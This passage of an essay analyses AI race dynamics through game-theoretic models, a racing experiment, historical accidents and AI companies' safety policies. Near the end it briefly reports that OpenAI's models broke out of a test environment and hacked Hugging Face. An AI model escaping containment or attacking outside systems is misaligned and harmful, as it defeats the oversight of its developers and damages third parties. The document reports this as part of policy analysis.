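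Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, present a model in which either game can arise. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of disaster, and they measure the harm from disaster relative to the value of a safe win. By their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty will race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races for a small chance to overtake it.

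In this model, a state that "pauses" can still win, more slowly but with no danger, so a pause is more like perfectly careful development than a ban. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban.

These writers disagree less about game theory than about how likely and how bad a loss of control would be. Whether states race depends on how each government judges that danger. If A's leaders think it is great and B's think it is negligible, B will race whatever A does, and in most of these models A's best response is to race too. The situation is therefore a stag hunt only if both governments fear the technology and each knows that the other does.

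### "If we do not build it, they will"

The usual argument for racing is short enough to fit in a slogan, but it needs four premises:

1. The technology is coming.
2. The first state to have it gains a decisive lead.
3. The rival is close and will not stop.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than the added danger of haste.

If the technology is not coming, states have no reason to fear that a rival will get it first, and racing wastes money and goodwill. Molecular manufacturing may be such a case. Often "coming" means that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone decides. That claim is weaker when only a few states could build it, as Katzke and Futerman think is true of superintelligence. If only two states can build something, and each does so because the other will, it arrives because of their choices, so its arrival can't also be the reason for them.

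If no decisive lead can be won, a state loses much less by holding back alone, and it can wait. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give such a lead only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat nuclear deterrents. With slower progress, rivals would keep up. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This shows how fast a lead in ordinary AI can fade, but not whether a lead in superintelligence would last.

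The third premise is that the rival is close behind and would race even if others stopped. If the rival is willing to race but far behind, the leader has time to be careful. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of racing, argued that a healthy American lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. If the rival is close but would stop if others did, the game is a stag hunt, and racing gives up the best outcome, in which everyone stops. This is the only premise that a state can make true by acting on it.

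The fourth premise is a comparison, which Katzke and Futerman illustrate with numbers. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. American leaders should build if they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, but not if they think human extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of the latter view when colleagues considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

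The comparison also assumes that victory for one's own side would be good. Katzke and Futerman doubt this, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners.

Even if all four premises hold, they are reasons not only to race but also to stop the rival, either by denying it the technology or by force. If the rival believes matching premises, both sides also have reason to seek an agreement that each can verify.

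### What makes the fear grow

A rival's secrecy keeps p low even when the rival is holding back. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same systems and each conclude that it is behind. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, on whom Katzke and Futerman draw, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also tend to reveal information that would help an enemy. A state may therefore restrain itself without its rival knowing.

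Cautious intelligence estimates can have the same effect. Jervis observed that states usually calculate conservatively. Suppose A and B are each actually 80 percent likely to show restraint, but each side's planners estimate the other's likelihood at 60 percent to be safe. Both estimates are now below two-thirds, so both states race, and the planners on each side can claim that events proved them right.

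Planners sometimes don't consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It discussed what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build.

Leaders also misread each other's alarm. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Jervis saw this as a typical mistake. A government that believes its rival knows its arms are defensive will take the rival's fear as proof of bad intentions. The opposite mistake can be worse, as when British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to provoke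 a needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

Some domestic groups benefit from the fear of a rival. Jervis expected cooperation to be especially hard where a military-industrial complex wants arms for their own sake. In AI, Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat to the technology industry, which they compare with earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in exaggerating foreign dangers. Abiri describes companies and politicians using the race as an argument against regulation. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Such a claim may still be true, but the company's interest in it is a good reason to check it.

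### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, partly because it can help to start one. The two payoff tables show that this could happen in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race regardless of what is said. In a stag hunt, a speech in A about winning the race lowers B's estimate of the chance that A will hold back. If that estimate falls below the threshold, B starts racing, and the speech has helped to start the race it described.

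Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Official American language has been much more warlike. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

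Defenders of the race story reply that China's ambitions are real. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that the institute supported this by citing the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement does show that pursuing superintelligence has supporters in China. But Alibaba is a company, and companies announce large investments for commercial as well as military reasons. Katzke and Futerman draw a similar distinction for the United States, arguing that it can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

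A stronger reply is that outsiders would struggle to tell a secret Chinese programme from no programme. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by saying that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to get there first. They also only forecast that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. The forecast is plausible if Chinese leaders see the situation as a stag hunt. If they already see it as a prisoner's dilemma, less American talk of a race would not change their minds, though Washington would lose little by trying it.

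## How does racing reduce safety?

Economists and political scientists have modelled two ways in which racing a rival might make a disaster more likely. A team may cut its precautions because they slow it down, or it may take as many precautions as before but reach a dangerous stage sooner, when people know less about how to handle it. Researchers developed nearly all of these models for AI, but the reasoning applies to any technology that is risky to develop and valuable to have first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, name nanotechnology alongside AI as something states might race for.

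### Paying for speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced a model that several later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

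Each added unit of precaution therefore slows a team by the same amount. Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a capability lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

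Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be just below s − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's safe victory. The laggard therefore overtakes if

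s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that in a close race, the laggard sets its safety at 1 − e times the leader's. This makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it chose any more safety.

| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
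| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Starting from the first row, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 helps as much as reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4.

In a close race, extra caution by the leader alone can make disaster more likely. In the second row, suppose the leader raised its safety from 0.5 to 0.6. The laggard could now win with safety just under 0.4, which it prefers to the 0.36 it would get by staying behind. The chance of disaster would rise from 50 percent to just over 60 percent because the less careful team would win.

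If both teams in that row could bind themselves to full precautions, the same team would win, but the leader's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.6. At maximum enmity, the laggard would have no reason to agree, because it gets nothing whether the leader wins safely or causes a disaster.

Enmity also depends on how much the loser loses, so sharing the prize should reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applied the model to a proposal that AI firms promise to donate part of any enormous profit. In the first row's example, suppose the winner must donate half the prize to causes, and both firms would consider the whole prize going to those causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, this is equivalent to cutting enmity from 1 to 0.625, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 68 percent.

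### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked how dangerous such a race is on average, before anyone knows how capable the teams are. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can easily win by taking risks when µ is small. The table shows results from their formulas at maximum enmity.

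| Teams | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and the best two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. When µ, the importance of capability, is 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

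More surprisingly, knowing more about capability can make teams less safe. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting a precaution would win the race or only add danger. Once each team learns its own capability, the weak ones cut precautions, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind. Strong teams are often in close races, so the danger falls more slowly as µ rises than it does when each team knows only its own capability.

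This is an argument against publishing how far each competitor has got, but not for secrecy in general. At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private. If e and µ are both 0.5, for example, the risk with two teams is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, when no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI was close to this situation when they wrote, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

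A newer model supports the worry that having more competitors makes a race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assumed that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

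In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. Whether it also adds danger depends on the number of firms. When there are only a few, they may put the extra resources into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe.

Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

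### Luck and desperate laggards

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a model of a race between two states, where a number m sets how reliably the better performer wins. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and as m grows, the model approaches Armstrong's. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning.

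Luck makes states more careful, because giving up a little safety no longer guarantees victory. It also changes how information affects safety. In an example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. A state that learns it is level with its rival gains much less from cutting corners if luck may decide the race. Armstrong's warning about publicity therefore applies mainly to races decided by small leads. Small leads may be more decisive late in a project, when everyone knows what remains to be done, than in its early years.

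Armstrong also assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the loser's precautions affect the risk too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. The race then becomes more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so has less reason to be careful.

A wider gap between rivals can be more dangerous, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), whereas in Armstrong's formula it is always safer. The paper looks at when states deploy a technology instead of waiting to learn how to make it less risky. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard may gamble on a dangerous version because it expects to lose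 otherwise, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Keeping a determined rival just behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it draw level, which is a problem for anyone who wants a lead in order to use it for safety.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. Competitors that have been avoiding the most dangerous versions may deploy one once it becomes safer. This can cancel part of the improvement, or even leave the world in more danger than before.

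### Reaching the danger too soon

Racing can be harmful even if nobody cuts precautions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI laboratories that always devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and choose only how much of the rest to use for making their models more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

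At any moment, a catastrophe could destroy what every laboratory stands to gain. Some of the risk comes from each month a powerful model is in use, and some from each step to a more powerful one. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A laboratory that goes slower therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends more months there.

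Gan then asked how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before anyone would accept it. He measured danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together. If the three laboratories decided jointly, they would accept the delay if it cut the danger by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their rewards a month later. A laboratory acting alone would demand 0.75 points, because it counts only the third of the danger that falls on itself. The delay would also hurt its chances of winning a commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

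| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the two others | about 20 months for the two others | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

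Restraint by one laboratory achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does. In this example its two rivals slow down somewhat, because the laboratory's absence makes the prize easier to win. But rivals don't always respond this way. When a laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with what every laboratory would earn anyway, and they speed up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors were more hopeful. According to UChicago News' account of their work, competitors should also slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

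Only the 69 months is a result of Gan's model. He took the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed the size of the prize and that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. He then adjusted how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of the prize until the laboratories in the model spent that share. These inputs are judgements, and Gan presented them as an illustration.

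The 69-month scenario is also close to a halt in capability research. A laboratory that uses 0.06 percent of its computing power for that research gets through the takeoff only because Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months, and so grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. The scenario with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

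The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. A takeoff that would take 36 months at full speed would take 84 under the rule. But the result depends on safety research making steady progress. If people learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and in the model even laboratories acting together would have no reason to slow down. Gan set the rate of learning by assuming that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

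Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies accept safety controls and audits. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce risk by making laboratories do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Part of the benefit would be lost because the laboratories would race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would cut the risk to about 4 percent. Gan did not model how well the audits would work, so these results assess the lack of a speed limit, not the audits.

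### When rivals can see each other and respond

Armstrong's teams choose once, and Gan's laboratories choose one rate of research and keep to it, but real competitors can change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed at any time, in a race with no set end point. Safety advances at a steady pace, which is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits.

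A firm's profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. If safety advances at speed g and a racing firm at speed 1, then racing means going faster than safety by 1 − g. When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm facing a rival that always races gains more than this by racing too, namely (1 − g)α, because slowing down would give up ground. Fudenberg and Koh compared these two gains with the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate:

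- **Below (1 − g)(α − β),** both firms race. They also prefer this to slowing down together, since they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.
- **Between the two values,** they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. This is much like the stag hunt.
- **Above (1 − g)α,** keeping pace is an equilibrium, but racing forever isn't. A leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

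In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, so the two values are 0.5 and 1. Faster progress in safety lowers both values, which makes restraint easier to sustain. More patient firms are also more willing to hold back.

This picture is more hopeful than Armstrong's because each firm can threaten to race later if the other cheats now. But the threat works only if cheating is discovered quickly. When firms can hide new models until release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. If the danger is moderate, the firms then keep holding back only if that delay is short enough.

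An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a very long delay, both may keep going because stopping alone would do them no good, in which case a disaster eventually becomes certain. A firm also has no reason to stop first if it thinks its rival is probably a fanatic that will never stop. When firms trust each other moderately, finding out sooner can do harm, because each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

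Fudenberg and Koh generally favour transparency, while Armstrong and his co-authors warned against it, but they mean different things by it. In Armstrong's model, a team learns how strong its rival is before making a single choice, whereas in the newer models a firm learns what its rival is doing and can still respond. Inspectors who report whether a competitor has slowed down are therefore more likely to help than a public ranking of who is ahead, though it may be hard in practice to provide one without the other.

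Gan found that publishing every research finding immediately would slow laboratories to the same pace as a common rule would, because any extra research by one would move them all forward together. In Armstrong's model, teams with equal and publicly known capabilities would take no precautions at all, because each could still get ahead by being less careful. Complete openness would therefore help only if laboratories couldn't use the shared findings faster than their rivals by taking fewer precautions. Gan also noted that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

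### Three assumptions behind the results

Armstrong's model depends mostly on the assumption that teams trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, and a version of this assumption appears in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It is plausible when precautions mean waiting for tests or moving staff away from the main project, but less so when careful work also prevents failures that would set the project back, since cutting that work could then make a team slower. Only experiments and evidence from real competitions can show which case is more common. Gan's argument does not need this assumption, because the laboratories he describes cause more danger by moving quickly even when their spending on safety stays the same.

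The second assumption is that a single winner takes everything. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, showed how much this matters with a model in which developers earn a small reward at each step as well as a large prize at the end. Developers who skip precautions move faster by a factor s but risk losing everything they have gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy pays better. If the final prize is close and far larger than the rewards along the way, careless developers often take over. If the prize is very distant, the steady rewards matter more and careful developers usually do better.

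When the prize is close, the result also depends on how risky carelessness is. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Developers are then better off if they all skip precautions when the risk is below a third, because the extra speed makes up for losing a third of the prizes. Above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without rules. Safety rules help only between those values, where developers would be better off if all were careful but end up careless. Han and colleagues assumed in their main model that the careless developer bears the loss, and reported that the result also holds when rivals share it. But they counted benefits to developers and not deaths among bystanders, so a risk worth taking in their model might still be intolerable to everyone else.

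For states, the nearest equivalent of the single prize is a decisive lead. If the loser could catch up afterwards, losing would do less harm, enmity in Armstrong's sense would be lower, and states could take more precautions. A government that stresses the importance of winning therefore raises the danger in these models, even if it spends no more on the technology.

The third assumption is that the danger ends when the race does. In Armstrong's model, the winning AI faces one test, and if it passes, everyone is safe. Gan counts risk only until the end of the takeoff period, reasoning that an AI still under control by then could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued, his common rule could no longer guarantee a total risk of 6 percent. The extra safety knowledge would still be useful, but a safe winner might also have to stop less careful rivals from finishing their own AIs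 later.

Much of the feared danger from molecular manufacturing would begin only once the technology had been built. Gubrud's war between states with assemblers could happen without a laboratory accident, and full precautions by both sides during development would not prevent it. These models cover the harm a race can do through carelessness or haste, but leave out the possibility that both sides build the technology safely and then use it against each other.

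## Do competitors really cut safety when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used a simple online game to test whether people give up safety for speed. Players competed for small sums of money.

### A race for a two-pound prize

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose simultaneously between "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

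Players also earned a few points each round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But unsafe choices raised the risk of a "setback", which would make a player lose everything earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. Its probability was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

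The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent, being unsafe is the best choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. A player in the 60 percent group should choose safety only if at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too, but in the 90 percent group being 3 percent sure is enough.

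Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which made risk much more tempting. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, one unsafe move has only a 10 percent chance of causing a setback, so the player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

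The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards. Participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 percent or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to gambling would affect their choices, but the results supported neither of these two main registered predictions. They added the 10 percent group later, and its higher rate is weak evidence that the level of risk mattered. About 69 percent of that group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

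The rival's last move mattered more. Players who had just been safe had nearly double the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe rather than safe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose unsafe about 65 percent of the time. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, just short of statistical significance. That figure may be too low, because the analysis treats any habit the two players picked up from each other as a fixed trait of the pair.

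The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A graph shows that players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the paper gives no percentages. In the regressions, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only if both players had just chosen safe. That increase would move a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to 57 percent. The result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When both players had just chosen unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Falling behind may therefore tempt people to choose unsafe after both players have been safe, without making them more likely to do so after both have been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions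 had failed.

### From players to governments

The experiment shows that people will repeatedly risk their own earnings in a race against a stranger they have no reason to fear, but not that the race causes them to do it. Every participant had a rival, so nobody knows how often the same people would have chosen the unsafe option alone. That option also paid more in each round, which gave them a reason to choose it even without a rival.

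The danger also fell only on players who won or tied. Players in the 90 percent group could sensibly stay half a step behind on purpose, since losers faced no risk. But losing a race to a careless rival does not protect a state from an accident that harms everyone.

Players could see everything their rival had done and how much risk it had built up, which governments rarely can, but they couldn't talk or sign agreements as governments can. Government decisions also involve ministers, generals and scientists, some of whom understand the danger and some of whom gain by ignoring it. The experiment is some evidence that people respond to a rival's risks by taking risks themselves, but it can't show how strongly states do so.

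### Two spaceflight disasters in 1967

Real accidents have the opposite weakness. The stakes are right, but nobody can rerun them without the rival.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board, which reported that April, never found out exactly what started it. The board blamed a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen, large amounts of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and a hatch that took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel.

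The board also found signs of haste. The manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders still to carry out, and issued 623 more afterwards. The haste came from President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing before 1970, which he had set weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit. But by the time of the fire, the United States was no longer behind. It had flown ten crewed Gemini missions since the last Soviet crewed flight, in March 1965. The worst decision was to use pure oxygen on the launch pad, and habit explains it better than rivalry does, because NASA had done the same throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fire.

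Secrecy may have played a small part. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in an oxygen fire in a test chamber in 1961, and the Soviet Union hid his death until 1986. But American researchers had already had oxygen fires of their own, so NASA had a warning anyway.

The Soviet Union really was behind when it launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. All three uncrewed test flights had gone wrong. One craft destroyed itself on the way down, one rocket exploded on the pad, and one craft came back with a hole burnt in its heat shield. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi describes the political pressure to fly a crew again after a two-year gap. In orbit, a solar panel failed to open, and controllers brought Komarov home early. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

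Rivalry explains well why the programme put a man on board after three failures. It explains the parachute's failure less well, since a programme under less pressure could have made the same mistake in design or manufacture. But that programme would probably have flown another test without a crew first, and might have found the fault without killing anyone.

### Plutonium in the Urals

Early Soviet plutonium production is a clearer case of a competitor that was behind and knowingly accepted harm. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the first production reactor, near Kyshtym in the Urals, started up in June 1948. By January 1949, the aluminium tubes that held its fuel had corroded and were leaking. The programme's managers could have discarded the fuel and waited for more, but uranium was scarce, so they chose to save it. Workers pulled out the irradiated fuel and sorted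 it by hand, taking heavy doses of radiation, and the programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, joined in. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the programme.

The same plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. Rivalry explains this only in part. The heaviest dumping came in 1950 and 1951, after the first Soviet bomb test, although the arms race was under way by then. Even during the war, when they too were in a hurry, the Americans stored the most radioactive waste from their own plutonium plant, Hanford, in tanks. Secrecy kept the villagers ignorant of the danger, and the Soviet police state, which built its nuclear plants partly with prison labour, had little need to consult them.

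### Safety policies that mention rivals

AI companies write down in advance what they will do about dangerous models, so their policies show how much weight they give to competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may lower only the requirements in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly admit that it is making it. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

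The last condition limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to keep a higher standard than the developer that triggered the clause. Even so, the least careful company with a dangerous system would influence the standard for the rest. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is in use, a second may add little risk, and every company in turn could reach that conclusion about its own model.

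Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, went further in February 2026, without waiting for a rival to release anything in particular. Version 3.0 of its safety policy removed an earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

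This is close to a direct statement that Anthropic loosened a safety rule for fear of falling behind. It is still a company's account of its own motives, and competition is a more respectable reason to give than cost. The rule was also a promise about the future, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in place. The new policy also commits the company to match a competitor's safety measures if they are more effective and cost about the same. Rivalry can therefore raise safety standards as well as lower them, at least where better measures cost little more.

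### Less time for testing

The best-known evidence of actual cuts concerns testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to look for dangers in some of its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People involved in the testing attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

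Both accounts could be true. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it can't replace an outside expert who needs weeks to find a danger nobody has thought of. The report relied on unnamed sources, and shorter testing does not prove that OpenAI missed anything. OpenAI was also one of the leaders at the time, so if competition did lead it to cut testing time, it acted out of fear of being overtaken, not because it had fallen behind.

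### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training while its main rival carried on, which the simplest models of racing don't predict. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

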